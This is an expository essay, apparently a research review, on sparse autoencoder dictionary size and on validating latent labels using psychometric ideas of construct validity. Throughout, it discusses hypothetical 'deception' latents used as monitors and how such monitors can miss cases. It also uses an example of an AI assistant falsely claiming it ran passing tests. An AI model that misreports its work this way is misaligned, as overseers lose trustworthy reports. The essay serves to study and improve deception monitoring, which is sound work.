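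On artificial data the true L0 is known. For real models, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso propose measuring how much the dictionary's directions overlap:

$$c_{\text{dec}}=\frac{2}{F(F-1)}\sum_{i<j}\left|\cos(\mathbf{d}_i,\mathbf{d}_j)\right|$$

where *F* is the width and **d**ᵢ is the direction of latent *i*. Latents that mix the same features have more similar directions, so the overlap should be lowest near the right L0. This worked on the artificial data. In Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B, the overlap rose sharply below an L0 of about 200, which was also where small sets of latents worked best as classifiers on more than a hundred tasks. Many public dictionaries have an L0 below 100, so the researchers conclude that most are too sparse.

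As the paper acknowledges, the test is better at ruling out bad settings than at finding the best one, because some of the curves are nearly flat over a wide range. It also relies on the model's own directions being almost perpendicular. If a model represents lying and fraud by similar directions, a correct dictionary will have overlapping latents too.

A dictionary may have no single right L0. At an L0 of 750, some latents in Gemma-2-2B seemed to become cleaner and others more mixed. For first letters in the same model, the 2024 absorption study got its best results at an L0 of roughly 25 to 100, depending on the layer, well below 200. The two studies used different dictionaries and tasks, so their results don't contradict each other, but an L0 that suits one group of concepts may be wrong for another.

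### Stitching dictionaries together

Researchers once hoped that a wide enough dictionary would contain the model's true features. Leask and colleagues call a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic (no unit breaks down into smaller ones). They tested completeness by moving latents between dictionaries of different widths, mainly a set of eight trained on GPT-2 that ranged from 768 to 98,304 latents.

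Leask and colleagues called a latent from the wider dictionary novel if its direction had a cosine similarity below 0.7 with every direction in the narrower one. Adding a novel latent to the narrower dictionary usually improved the reconstruction, so the narrower dictionary had missed some information. Adding one of the other latents usually made the reconstruction worse, because the combined dictionary then represented the same information twice. They therefore swapped those latents in for similar ones in the narrower dictionary. By alternating additions and swaps, they went from 768 latents to 12,288, and both kinds of step improved the reconstruction on average.

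When the dictionary's width doubled from 768 to 1,536 latents, 657 of the latents in the wider dictionary had no close counterpart in the narrower one. One of these responded to the phrase "make sure", and the nearest directions in the narrower dictionary had a similarity of only about 0.3. The squared error fell with every doubling, from 2.72 at 768 latents to 1.14 at 98,304, so it did not show when to stop widening the dictionary.

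One way to test whether latents can be split into smaller parts is to train a second sparse autoencoder on their directions. For a dictionary with 49,152 latents, the second autoencoder expressed each direction as a sum of about four parts from a set of 2,304. The latent for Albert Einstein split into parts for science, famous people, astronomy, German, electricity and words starting with a capital E. A language model that saw only descriptions of a latent's parts picked the right latent out of five 73% of the time. Many of the 2,304 parts also resembled latents in an ordinary dictionary of about that size.

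The researchers explain such composite latents with coloured shapes. A small dictionary can describe three colours and three shapes with six latents, two of which are active on a blue square. A larger one can give each of the nine combinations its own latent, so only one is active on each shape. The larger dictionary is sparser, but it no longer shows that blue squares and blue circles share a colour.

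Leask and colleagues conclude that no single width gives a complete list of atomic features. The evidence that small dictionaries are incomplete is convincing, although the number of novel latents depends on the threshold, which they set at 0.7 for GPT-2 and 0.4 for Gemma. The evidence that latents aren't atomic is weaker, because the second autoencoder left 45% of the variance in the directions unexplained and was trained to describe directions as sums of parts. A model could have a distinct internal state for Einstein whose direction lies close to those for science and Germany. Their advice to try several widths and choose the one that suits the task doesn't depend on whether latents are atomic.

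### Nested dictionaries and description length

Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, try to avoid choosing between broad and narrow latents. Their design, which takes its name from Russian nesting dolls, trains several widths within one dictionary by minimising

$$\mathcal{L}=\sum_{m\in\mathcal{M}}\|\mathbf{x}-\hat{\mathbf{x}}_m\|^2$$

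plus a small term that keeps latents in use. Here x̂ₘ is the reconstruction from the first *m* latents alone, and the list 𝓜 contains five widths from 2,048 to 65,536. Suppose an early latent responds to female words and a later one to the name "Lily". The early latents have to reconstruct "Lily" without the later one, so the general latent can't become inactive on that name without increasing the error. In a small model trained on children's stories, the general latent did become inactive on "Lily" when an ordinary dictionary grew from 300 latents to 1,000. A nested dictionary with 25,000 latents kept both the general latent and the specific one.

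On the first-letter test in Gemma-2-2B, with 40 latents active on average, the nested design had an absorption rate of 0.05, compared with 0.49 for a standard design. It explained slightly less of the variance in the activations (70% instead of 72%) and took about 50% longer to train.

However, *Feature Hedging* points out that the early levels of a nested dictionary are narrow, so they mix correlated features. Absorption subtracts specific features from a general latent's encoder, while mixing adds them, so Chanin and colleagues tried to cancel the two effects by giving the early levels less weight. This did better than both the standard and the fully nested design on several measures, but they show that one set of weights can't always balance every feature. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) adds that nesting doesn't guarantee the same useful latents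 across training runs or sparsity levels. Researchers still have to choose the width of each level.

Another approach is to choose the dictionary that describes the activations in the fewest bits. Identifying one latent takes 10 bits in a dictionary of 1,024 latents and 20 bits in one of about a million. If we ignore the bits needed to record activation strengths, the wider dictionary is worth using only if it needs at most half as many active latents. This is the nearest equivalent to BIC, since it penalizes extra latents. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso describe a 2024 proposal of this kind by Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey, but object that it can compare only dictionaries with nearly equal reconstruction error. Changing L0 at a fixed width changes that error, so the method can't select L0 on its own.

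### The comparison with latent classes

In both fields, the number of classes or latents an analyst chooses limits which concepts can appear. A model with four classes of internet user can't have a separate class for a fifth type, and a dictionary of 768 latents had no latent for "make sure". Better fit doesn't determine which number to choose in either field.

However, the methods for choosing the number of classes don't carry over directly to choosing a dictionary size, because BIC and the bootstrap test both need a likelihood. Researchers choose dictionaries by their reconstruction error and sparsity, which don't give a likelihood without further assumptions about the errors and the strengths of the latents.

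Latent classes also differ from dictionary latents in that each person belongs to one class, while many latents can be active on the same token. If an analyst divides "social users" into gamers and chatters, the members of the old class move to the new ones. But a latent for words starting with S should still be active on "short" when "short" has its own latent. Absorption is an error only because general and specific latents can be active together. For the same reason, a "deception" latent and a "fabricated results" latent in the same dictionary are not necessarily duplicates.

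### Concepts that fill a curve

So far, the examples have assumed that each feature has one direction. Some concepts instead vary continuously, like the compass bearings in the earlier example of a circle of activations. With one latent active at a time and *n* evenly spaced directions, the average squared error on the circle is

$$\frac12-\frac{n}{4\pi}\sin\frac{2\pi}{n}$$

which falls from the earlier 0.18 for four directions to 0.05 for eight and 0.013 for sixteen. If the activations held just four separate features, the error would reach zero at four latents. On the circle it keeps falling, although there is only one concept, so no number of latents is the correct one.

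*Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) found structures of this kind in real models. In Llama-3.1-8B, the activations for days of the week form a loop, and those for colours, temperatures and ages also lie on smooth shapes. Moving an activation gradually from the average for Wednesday to the average for Thursday changed the model's output smoothly, so the shape affects what the model does.

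A dictionary can represent such a shape in two ways. A small group of latents can span the whole space that contains it, with their strengths indicating the position, or each latent can cover one stretch of the shape. Bhalla and colleagues trained five types of sparse autoencoder at several widths and sparsities, and found a mixture of the two, with many partly redundant latents for each shape. For calendar years, most dictionaries had some latents that responded to the final digit, and so became active every ten years, and others that carried information about the decade. "Ends in 7" and "the 1980s" are both accurate labels, but neither alone shows that the model arranges years along a curve.

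Bhalla and colleagues argue that different training runs can therefore give different decompositions that are equally valid. They suggest interpreting groups of latents instead of single ones. To find the groups, they looked for latents that are active together, or that exclude each other, more than their individual frequencies would predict. This recovered known groups for temperature, colour and political bias, and a new one for degrees of uncertainty in scientific measurement. Grouping latents by similar direction did not separate the known groups well, because latents that cover different parts of a curve can point in quite different directions. They describe their method as a workaround, since latents that respond to several things at once blur the groups.

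### None, one or twelve deception latents

Suppose a narrow dictionary has no latent labelled "deception", a wider one has one, and a still wider one has twelve. The absence of a "deception" latent in the narrowest dictionary is weak evidence that the model has no state for deception, because the concept may be spread across latents with other labels. *Feature Hedging* notes that even extremely wide dictionaries seem to miss features. The twelve latents in the widest dictionary could be fragments of one concept, separate states for different kinds of deception, or ranges on a scale from mild exaggeration to fabrication.

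Comparing the twelve latents as a group with the single latent is more informative than counting them. If the twelve are together active on the same texts as the single latent, and at similar strengths, the two dictionaries capture the same concept and differ only in how finely they divide it. If the twelve also respond to invented test results and the single latent does not, a monitor based on the single latent would miss those cases. One dictionary is therefore not enough to conclude that the model has a deception feature. It shows only that a latent with that label appears at a particular width and L0, and claims about the model should rest on what remains when those settings change.

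## Can a measure look sound when it measures nothing?

Even a stable pattern in the data may come from something other than the attribute researchers name it after. In 2017 Andrew Maul, who studies psychological measurement, tested whether the usual checks on a questionnaire would reveal this, using questions he had designed to mean nothing.

### Questionnaires about nothing

Maul started with an established scale of eight statements about whether people can change how intelligent they are. He replaced "intelligence" with the nonsense word "gavagai", so respondents rated statements such as "You can always substantially change how gavagai you are". In a second study, the items were the placeholder Latin that designers use to try out page layouts. In a third, each item was only a number, with no wording.

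Psychologists usually check the reliability of such a scale with Cronbach's alpha. For *k* items with an average correlation of *r̄*, its standardised form is

$$\alpha=\frac{k\,\bar r}{1+(k-1)\,\bar r}$$

Eight items with an average correlation of 0.56 have a Cronbach's alpha of 0.91, the value Maul found for the gavagai items. The Latin and blank items both reached 0.96. Factor analysis also gave clean results. Two factors explained 99% of the variance that the gavagai items shared, and a single factor explained 92% for the Latin items and 98% for the blank ones. Gavagai scores also correlated at 0.41 with scores on the original intelligence scale, and researchers often cite such correlations as evidence of validity.

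Maul concluded that we should expect survey answers to produce good-looking statistics by default, so these statistics are poor evidence that a scale measures anything. Rhemtulla, Borsboom and van Bork (2017), in *How to Measure Nothing*, thought this went too far, since researchers usually have to reword and drop items before a scale produces such good statistics. They attributed Maul's results to his items being interchangeable. Alpha and factor analysis depend only on the correlations between items. Someone who takes "gavagai" to mean "confident" will answer all eight questions consistently, and so will someone who takes it to mean "fit". The scale may therefore measure something, such as how changeable people think their chosen attribute is.

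### What the respondents were doing

Arias, Ponce and colleagues (2020), in *A valid and reliable measure of nothing*, repeated the gavagai study with 610 people and then asked whether they had given the word a meaning. In all, 81.3% had:

| Meaning given to "gavagai" | Share of respondents | Alpha | Correlation with the intelligence scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | 12.6% | 0.97 | 0.94 |
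| Personality | 17.9% | 0.97 | 0.65 |
| Something else | 50.8% | 0.94 | 0.43 |
| None | 18.7% | 0.55 | 0.21 |
| Everyone together | 100% | 0.92 | 0.54 |

The "something else" answers included grit, physical appearance and Gwyneth Paltrow. Alpha was 0.94 in this group even though its members had quite different things in mind, so a high alpha doesn't show that respondents understood the questions in the same way. Respondents reported these meanings after they had also filled in the intelligence version, so some may have come up with one in hindsight. But if most had done so, it would be hard to explain why alpha was so much lower among people who reported no meaning.

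In a second study, 548 people rated how accurately seven invented adjectives, such as "cethonit" and "wirington", described them. A single factor fitted the ratings almost perfectly, with a comparative fit index of 0.99, where 1 is the best possible value. Seven real adjectives for extraversion fitted less well, with an index of 0.85.

However, a latent class model with three classes fitted the invented adjectives far better than the factor model did (a BIC of 7,701 against 8,749), while the factor model did better for the real adjectives. About 51% of people scattered their answers, 41% mostly chose the lowest option, and 8% mostly chose the middle one. These are response styles, habits of answering unrelated to a question's content. They can look like a trait because someone who chooses the lowest option for one invented word tends to choose it for the others. Every pair of items then has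 about the same correlation, which is what a single factor with equal loadings predicts.

Arias and colleagues also fitted a model with a continuous latent variable that doesn't assume the answer options run in order from "very inaccurate" to "very accurate". Its BIC was 7,645, slightly better than the three-class model's. So there is strong evidence that people were not placing themselves on an ordered scale, but weaker evidence that they fell into three groups.

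The same respondents rated seven ordinary statements on unrelated subjects, such as advertising and the stock market, and factor analysis found no structure in the answers. The method can therefore give a negative result, but this was an easy test because the statements came from a scale whose designer had picked them for being almost uncorrelated.

Good fit is therefore not evidence of validity, since a factor model can fit answers produced by a mixture of response styles almost perfectly. A structure can also be real while its name is wrong. People who read "gavagai" as "intelligence" were reporting a genuine belief about intelligence. In both studies the statistics for the whole sample looked fine, and the problem showed only in a comparison, either with people who gave the word no meaning or with a rival model of the same answers.

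### How researchers score automatic labels

For sparse autoencoders, the nearest thing to alpha is a score for how well a latent's label predicts when the latent is active. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, describe the standard procedure. Once a language model has written the label, a second model, the scorer, sees only the label and some new passages. There are three common tasks for the scorer:

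- In simulation, it predicts how strongly the latent is active on each token, and the score is the correlation with the real strengths.
- In detection, it judges whether each passage activates the latent anywhere.
- In fuzzing, it sees passages with some tokens highlighted and judges whether these are the tokens that activate the latent.

Researchers often report detection and fuzzing as an AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. If *s*⁺ is the scorer's confidence on a randomly chosen positive example and *s*⁻ its confidence on a negative one, then

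$$\text{AUROC}=P(s^+>s^-)+\tfrac12 P(s^+=s^-)$$

A scorer that guesses gets 0.5 and a perfect one gets 1. If a latent is active only on the word "return" and its label is "the word 'return'", the score will be close to 1 whether or not the network makes any use of the word.

The same label can also score differently on different tasks. Paulo and colleagues point out that a label can do well on fuzzing and worse on detection if it identifies the right tokens but not the right contexts.

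### Networks that have learned nothing

In 2009 a group of neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The standard analysis of the time found brain regions that seemed to respond to the emotions in the pictures. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that interpretability needs similar tests, where researchers run a complete analysis on a system they know lacks the mechanism in question. In its example, a probe on a language model with random weights did better than chance at telling positive film reviews from negative ones.

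Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, applied this test to sparse autoencoders. They used Pythia models with between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters, and trained dictionaries on several versions of each:

- the ordinary trained model;
- the model at the very start of its training;
- the model with all its weights replaced by random numbers of the same mean and variance;
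- the same, but with the trained embeddings (the lists of numbers that represent each token on entry) left in place;
- a noise control, which kept the trained weights but gave every occurrence of a token a fresh random embedding.

Heap and colleagues then scored 100 latents from each dictionary by fuzzing. In the largest model, scores for the trained and randomised versions overlapped at every layer tested, while the noise control scored close to chance. The gap was wider in small models, which agrees with an earlier finding they cite that such scores separate trained from random one-layer networks.

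The noise control rules out the simplest explanation, that the scorer scores any label highly. Even in a randomised network, a word produces the same embedding every time it occurs. A latent can therefore respond consistently to "return", and the label "the word 'return'" will be correct, but this doesn't show that the network has learned anything about returning.

Heap and colleagues illustrate how structure in the input can survive random weights. Suppose an input **x** is a sum of a few directions from a long list, so that **x** = *D***z**, where the columns of *D* are the directions and most entries of **z** are zero. Multiplying by a random matrix *W* gives

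$$W\mathbf{x}=(WD)\,\mathbf{z}$$

The directions have changed, but the same few entries of **z** are active, so a sparse autoencoder could still find them. Real networks also apply nonlinear steps. In small simulations, random networks with such steps seemed to make their inputs sparser, even when the inputs were noise. Heap and colleagues leave open which of these two effects explains their main result. *Position* (2026), which argues for studying how models change during training, lists separating a network's computation from the structure of its data as an open problem.

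### Dictionaries that have learned only in part

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) kept the trained network and randomized part of the autoencoder instead. They trained dictionaries of 73,728 latents on one layer of Gemma-2-2B and compared ordinary training with three restricted versions. With a frozen decoder, the latents' directions are random and fixed. With a frozen encoder, the encoder weights are random and fixed, and training adjusts only the activation thresholds and the decoder. With a soft-frozen decoder, the directions start random and can move, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting direction.

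The best restricted version came close to the trained dictionary on each of three common measures. The interpretability measure is the share of passages that a scorer classifies correctly from a latent's label, which was 0.87 for the restricted version and 0.90 for the trained dictionary. The probing test picks the latent that best predicts a concept such as sentiment. The restricted version scored 0.69 and the trained dictionary 0.72, where guessing gives 0.50. In the causal editing test, the researchers replace some of the latents' values for "Paris" with those for "Tokyo". The model should then place Paris in Japan but still write that its people speak French. The restricted version scored 0.73 on this test and the trained dictionary 0.72.

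These near-matches come from different versions, and none of them matches the trained dictionary on everything:

| Version | Variance explained | Probing | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The abstract's claim that the baselines "match" trained dictionaries is too strong. Across two models and three layers, the trained dictionaries did significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons on probing and 20 of 30 on causal editing, even though each comparison rested on only three training runs. In two of the three layers, the causal editing scores were all close to 0.5. The score averages how often an edit changes the intended fact and how often it leaves other facts alone, so an edit that did nothing would also get about 0.5. Similar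 scores in those layers are therefore very weak evidence that the baselines match the trained dictionaries.

The soft-frozen decoder, which produced the interpretability figure of 0.87, is also less random than its name suggests, because its directions have plenty of room to learn. A direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can have a similarity of 0.6 to a feature at right angles to that point, since 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. By comparison, two random directions in this layer's 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02.

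More importantly, the encoder in this version trains freely, and it determines when a latent is active, which is all the label score tests. With a frozen encoder, only about 30% of latents scored above 0.7. The experiment therefore shows that a high label score is weak evidence about a latent's direction, which is what matters for steering. It doesn't show that random latents are as easy to label as trained ones.

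The probing result is harder to dismiss. Among 73,728 latents, some will correlate with almost any concept by chance, and the test uses the best one. Searching a dictionary for its best "deception" latent involves the same selection.

Korznikov and colleagues also tested whether autoencoders recover features known to exist. They generated artificial 100-dimensional activations from 3,200 random directions, with about 20 active at a time and some far more common than others. Four autoencoder designs each explained about 71% of the variance. Three recovered only 7% to 9% of the true directions, nearly all of them among the most common, while TopK recovered 43%. When all the directions were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them, but a close relative, BatchTopK, recovered 3 of the 3,200.

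An autoencoder can reconstruct well with the wrong directions because, with so many in so few dimensions, many sets of 20 give a fair approximation. The researchers doubt that TopK's advantage carries over to real models, where its restricted versions also came close to the trained one. Real features may be easier or harder to find than 3,200 unrelated directions. But if frequency matters as much in real models, a state that occurs only when a model deceives someone is among the least likely to get its own latent.

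### Averages and individual latents

Heap and colleagues compare average scores, which can hide a few good latents, and they don't claim that sparse autoencoders find nothing in trained models. Suppose 95% of the latents from a trained network respond to single words and score 0.80, while 5% respond to abstract ideas and score 0.90. The average is 0.805, almost the same as for a randomised network where every latent responds to a single word and scores 0.80.

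To look for such a difference, they measured how widely each latent's activity is spread over different tokens. If *p*ₜ is the share of its activity that falls on token *t* in its strongest examples, the entropy is

$$H=-\sum_t p_t\log_2 p_t$$

Token entropy is 0 for a latent that is active on only one token, and 4 for one equally active on 16. In trained models, entropy rose from layer to layer, as expected if later layers represent more abstract things. In randomised models, it was generally lower and did not rise like this. Entropy was also high in the noise control, where latents had no consistent meaning, so it is a sign of abstraction only when the label also scores well. Even then it is a rough measure, because a latent for the word "lie" in a dozen spellings and languages would have high entropy without representing anything as abstract as deception.

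Judging latents one at a time runs into a different problem. van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, scored the same latents repeatedly while changing one part of the procedure. They report the intraclass correlation, the share of the variation in scores that comes from lasting differences between latents. A value near 1 means that the latents keep their relative scores, and a value near 0 means that they don't. For Pythia-160M the results were:

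| What changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing |
|---|---|---|---|
| The sample of passages | −0.02 | 0.18 | 0.35 |
| The collection of texts | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.08 |
| The model that wrote the label | 0.57 | 0.75 | 0.30 |
| The wording of the label | 0.86 | 0.82 | 0.24 |

The averages were much steadier. The mean detection score, for example, varied only from 0.655 to 0.688 across four collections of texts. But the ten latents that scored best on simulation or detection with one sample of passages overlapped with the ten best on another sample about as much as expected by chance. Some of the change between collections may be legitimate, since a latent for computer code has little to respond to in Wikipedia, but the sample of passages is arbitrary and shouldn't affect the ranking. Agreement can also be low because the latents hardly differ in quality, in which case there is no point in ranking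 them.

These results do little to weaken Heap and colleagues' comparison of averages. They are a bigger problem for anyone who singles out a "deception" latent because its label once scored 0.9.

### Scoring latents without labels

A low score can mean that a latent is incoherent, or just that its label is bad. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, propose leaving out the label. In their main test, the judge sees five short passages with certain tokens highlighted. Four of them activate the latent, and the judge has to find the one that doesn't, which random guessing would do 20% of the time.

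The two researchers judged 56 latents from a small language model, SmolLM2 135M, themselves and found the intruder 65% of the time. They scored above 80% on a third of the latents and below 30% on one in seven. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy on each latent correlated at 0.84 with theirs, so a language model can do most of the judging. A method that needs less compute, checking whether activating passages have similar embeddings, correlated at only 0.48.

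The intruder test removes one source of error and allows for latents that people recognise but can't easily put into words. But it doesn't replace the comparison with a random network, because four passages with "return" highlighted are easy to tell from a fifth with a different word highlighted, whether or not the network has learned anything. The test also can't justify the name given to a latent. If four passages come from crime novels and the intruder is a recipe, a judge will pick out the recipe without deciding whether the latent responds to deception, crime or fiction.

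### Which control fits which claim

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* notes that different controls answer different questions, and that they are cheap to build for a neural network. A researcher should therefore choose the control that could refute the particular claim:

| Claim | Control | What a similar result would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| The label score reflects a consistent response to the text | Give each occurrence of a token a fresh random embedding | The scorer gives high marks to almost anything |
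| The model learned this feature in training | Repeat the whole analysis on the same network with random weights | Structure in the text is enough to produce it |
| The model's layers compute the feature | Randomise the layers but keep the trained embeddings | The embeddings already supply it |
| Training the autoencoder found the right direction, or the right rule for when the latent is active | Freeze the decoder, or the encoder, at random values | The measure doesn't depend on what that part learned |
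| One latent stands out as a detector of the concept | Search an equally large random dictionary for its best latent | The size of the search explains the success |
| The latent responds to a concept and not to certain words | Score a rival label that only lists the latent's most common tokens | The words are enough |

Suppose the best of 70,000 latents separates deceptive transcripts from honest ones with 80% accuracy. If the same search reaches 78% in a dictionary trained on a randomised copy of the model, nearly all of the success comes from the wording of the transcripts. The deceptive ones may mention money more often, for example. If the search reaches only 55% there, the original latent depends on something the model learned, but that could be the topic of fraud rather than the act of deceiving.

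## What evidence would show that a feature deserves its name?

Controls such as random weights can show that a latent captures something the model learned, but not that it captures a particular concept, such as deception. Psychologists faced the same problem with personality tests in the 1950s. An employer can check a typing test against typing at work, but there was no trusted record of how anxious each person is to check an anxiety score against. In *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, Cronbach and Meehl (1955) proposed construct validation, a way to evaluate tests without such a record.

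### A network of predictions

Their main example is an imaginary test X, which correlates at 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear that they have failed a psychology exam. That correlation is enough if we only want to predict sweating. But if someone claims that the test measures proneness to anxiety, the correlation has other possible explanations, such as high scorers caring more about academic success. Further findings help us choose between these explanations. Test X correlates at 0.45 with ratings of tenseness by people who live with the students, and at 0.68 with an established anxiety scale. It has almost no correlation with social class or career aims, which counts against the academic explanation.

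Cronbach and Meehl use the term nomological network for the whole set of expected relations that connect constructs to one another and to things we can observe. On their account, the network gives a construct its meaning, so people with different networks can draw opposite conclusions from the same data. Suppose one psychologist uses "aggressiveness" only for open assault, and another includes repressed hostility. The same evidence may convince the first that a test doesn't measure aggressiveness and the second that it does.

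"Deception" is just as ambiguous, since some people count withholding information as deception while others require a false statement. A researcher who labels a latent "deception" should say which meaning they intend and what follows from it. If the latent tracks the model's attempts to mislead its user, it should be more active when misleading the user would help the model finish its task. Its activity should also be unrelated to the length of the answer.

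When a prediction fails, the test may not measure the construct, the theory behind the prediction may be wrong, or the experiment may have been faulty. The researcher may change the interpretation, but Cronbach and Meehl insist on testing the new one on fresh data. If a "deception" latent fails on half the test cases and the researcher renames it "deception about money", the new label fits those cases because the researcher chose it to fit them.

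Successful predictions support a feature's name more when they are varied than when they are similar. One personality scale, developed on patients diagnosed with psychopathic personality, also gave high scores to hunters who had carelessly shot someone and to professional actors. A simple description of behaviour that covers both groups is hard to find, yet clinicians who knew the scale would have expected both results. A rival explanation is unlikely to predict such different findings. Similarly, successful predictions on customer service chats, coding sessions and negotiations would support a "deception" label better than successful predictions on three sets of customer service chats.

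### Does the attribute have to exist?

*The Concept of Validity* (Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden, 2004) gives a simpler definition, in which a test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and differences in it cause differences in the scores. A network of correlations guarantees neither condition. Suppose researchers obtain all their deceptive transcripts by telling a model to lie, and a latent responds to that instruction. Its activity would correlate with false statements, raters' judgments of dishonesty and later contradictions. Every prediction tested so far would succeed, even though the latent is activated by the instruction rather than by deception.

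Cronbach and Meehl could reply that this network is incomplete, because it includes no prediction about deception the model wasn't instructed to commit. The two views therefore often lead to the same experiment, but they differ over what it means to say that a latent measures deception. On the network view, "deception" gets its meaning from a set of relations, and a latent can fit them more or less well. On the causal view, no latent can measure deception if the model has no state of deceiving, however many predictions succeed.

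For a model feature, the causal view requires evidence that the model has an internal state that distinguishes misleading someone from making an honest mistake, and that changing this state alone changes the latent's activity. Steering instead tests whether changing the latent changes the output.

Freiesleben (2026), in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, prefers the network view for benchmarks, the standard tests of what models can do. He argues that it is unclear what it would mean for a model to possess reasoning as an internal attribute, and that interpretability research has mostly found mechanisms for narrow things, such as the Golden Gate Bridge or addition. His position is reasonable for benchmarks, which record only a model's answers. It is less convincing for latents, because anyone who says that a latent represents the model's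 deception has already claimed that an internal state exists. The network is still useful for latents as a source of predictions to test.

### Scores that are too narrow or too broad

The psychologist Samuel Messick treated validity as a judgment about how people interpret and use a score. In *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995), he describes two main threats to it. Construct underrepresentation occurs when a measure leaves out part of what it is meant to measure. Construct-irrelevant variance occurs when something else affects the scores, as when a science exam with long, difficult passages gives poor readers lower marks than their knowledge of science deserves.

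A latent can both underrepresent a concept and vary for reasons irrelevant to it. For example, a "deception" latent might be inactive on fabricated test results but active on crime novels. Fixing one fault can make the other worse, since lowering the threshold for raising an alarm would flag more fabricated results and more novels.

Messick also counts the consequences of using a test as evidence about its validity, but only when one of these faults causes them. Suppose a company uses the latent to interrupt suspicious conversations. If the system keeps interrupting novelists, that is evidence against the label. If it correctly interrupts deceptive answers but customers dislike the delay, the problem is the company's policy, and the label may still be accurate.

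### Why the original examples can't confirm a label

Suppose the 20 passages that activate a latent most strongly are all news reports of fraud, and someone labels the latent "deception". The label fits these passages because it was written to fit them. The fit is still some evidence that the latent is coherent, since an incoherent latent might have no label that fits. But "fraud", "crime news" and "money" also fit, so the passages are no reason to prefer "deception". A case study by Mechanistic Validity, an online framework for evaluating claims about the inner workings of neural networks, calls this kind of confirmation circular.

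Scoring a label on new passages, as the detection task does, can expose one that fits only the passages used to write it. *C²R* (2026), which proposes a way to reduce splitting and absorption, used 15 samples to write each label and 15 unseen ones to test it. Such a test may still not distinguish "deception" from "fraud". If the latent's active passages are about fraud and the inactive ones are recipes and football reports, either label is enough to tell them apart.

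*Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 138 studies, grades the evidence for a latent's label. Selected activating examples are weak evidence, and correct predictions on unseen positive and negative examples are moderate. Stronger evidence comes from testing the label on hard negatives, which are near misses it should exclude, and from showing that it distinguishes the latent from similar ones. A label such as "deception" is too vague to identify a latent if it describes five others equally well.

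### Contrast cases

Good contrast cases change the concept and keep as much else as possible the same. For example, the sentence "All the tests passed" could appear in four transcripts of an AI assistant:

| Situation | Should a latent for "the assistant is deceiving" be active? |
|---|---|
| The assistant ran the tests and they passed | No |
| The assistant knows that it never ran the tests | Yes |
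| The assistant ran the tests, but a faulty tool reported failures as passes | No |
| The assistant is writing a story in which a programmer tells this lie | No |

A latent that responds to the sentence itself will be active in all four transcripts. The faulty-tool transcript distinguishes a latent for deception from one for false statements, and the story distinguishes it from one for lying as a subject. But a latent that responds to coding sessions without a test run could be active in exactly the transcripts where a deception latent should be. The researcher therefore also needs a transcript in which the assistant skips the tests and admits it. Each comparison rules out only the alternative labels that someone has thought of.

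*Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (Klotz, Dantas and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of this kind on image models. The researchers matched latents to concepts that people had marked in images, then checked the matches using pairs of synthetic images that differed in exactly one attribute. In this test, increasing the number of latents relative to the activation's dimensions could make the latents follow the changed attribute less well. Such pairs are harder to make for deception, because whether a statement is deceptive depends on its context, and changing the context changes other things too.

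### Jingle and jangle

Psychologists have long had names for two common labelling errors. In the jingle fallacy, people assume two measures capture the same thing because they share a name. In the jangle fallacy, they assume two measures capture different things because their names differ. *Escaping the Jingle-Jangle Jungle* illustrates the jingle fallacy with two scales called "orderliness", one with the item "I do unexpected things" and the other with "I can never find anything". The first scale may be closer to spontaneity. For the jangle fallacy, it gives the example of "grit" and "conscientiousness".

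Different psychological tests often share a name. *Psychological measures aren’t toothbrushes* reports that one database contains 15 different tests named "job satisfaction scale" and 19 named "theory of planned behavior questionnaire".

A jangle could arise with latents if two training runs produced the same latent and different people labelled it "fabrication" and "overclaiming". A report might then count one finding twice. A jingle is more dangerous for safety work. Suppose one team shows that its "deception" probe detects lies, and another team builds a monitor on a latent that is also labelled "deception" but responds to descriptions of scams. Readers may trust the monitor because of evidence about the probe. *Beyond redundancy* notes that psychologists have paid more attention to jangles, partly because standard statistical tools detect overlapping measures fairly easily.

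Researchers can search for both errors automatically. *Semantic embeddings reveal and address taxonomic incommensurability in psychological measurement* compares how similar two scales' names are with how similar their contents are. Similar names with dissimilar contents suggest a jingle, and the reverse suggests a jangle. Researchers could check a dictionary of features in the same way, by comparing how similar two features' labels are with how similar their activations are. The number of errors found would depend on the similarity cutoffs, as it does for psychological scales.

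A suspicious pair then needs closer examination. Blötner (2025), in *Extending Lawson and Robins' (2021) guideline*, recommends comparing how two measures correlate with outside criteria and hypothesizing where the correlations should be equal or different. If one "deception" latent correlates at 0.50 with fabricated test results and another at 0.05, evidence about the first shouldn't be used to support the second.

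### Several traits, several methods

A high correlation between two measures can come from the method they share. Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, illustrate this with a 1934 study of schoolchildren. When the children rated one another, courtesy correlated with honesty at 0.74. But these courtesy ratings correlated at only 0.13 with a word-association test of courtesy. The ratings seem to have reflected a general opinion of each child more than the separate traits.

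Campbell and Fiske's solution was to measure several traits by several methods and put all the correlations in one table. They set four requirements:

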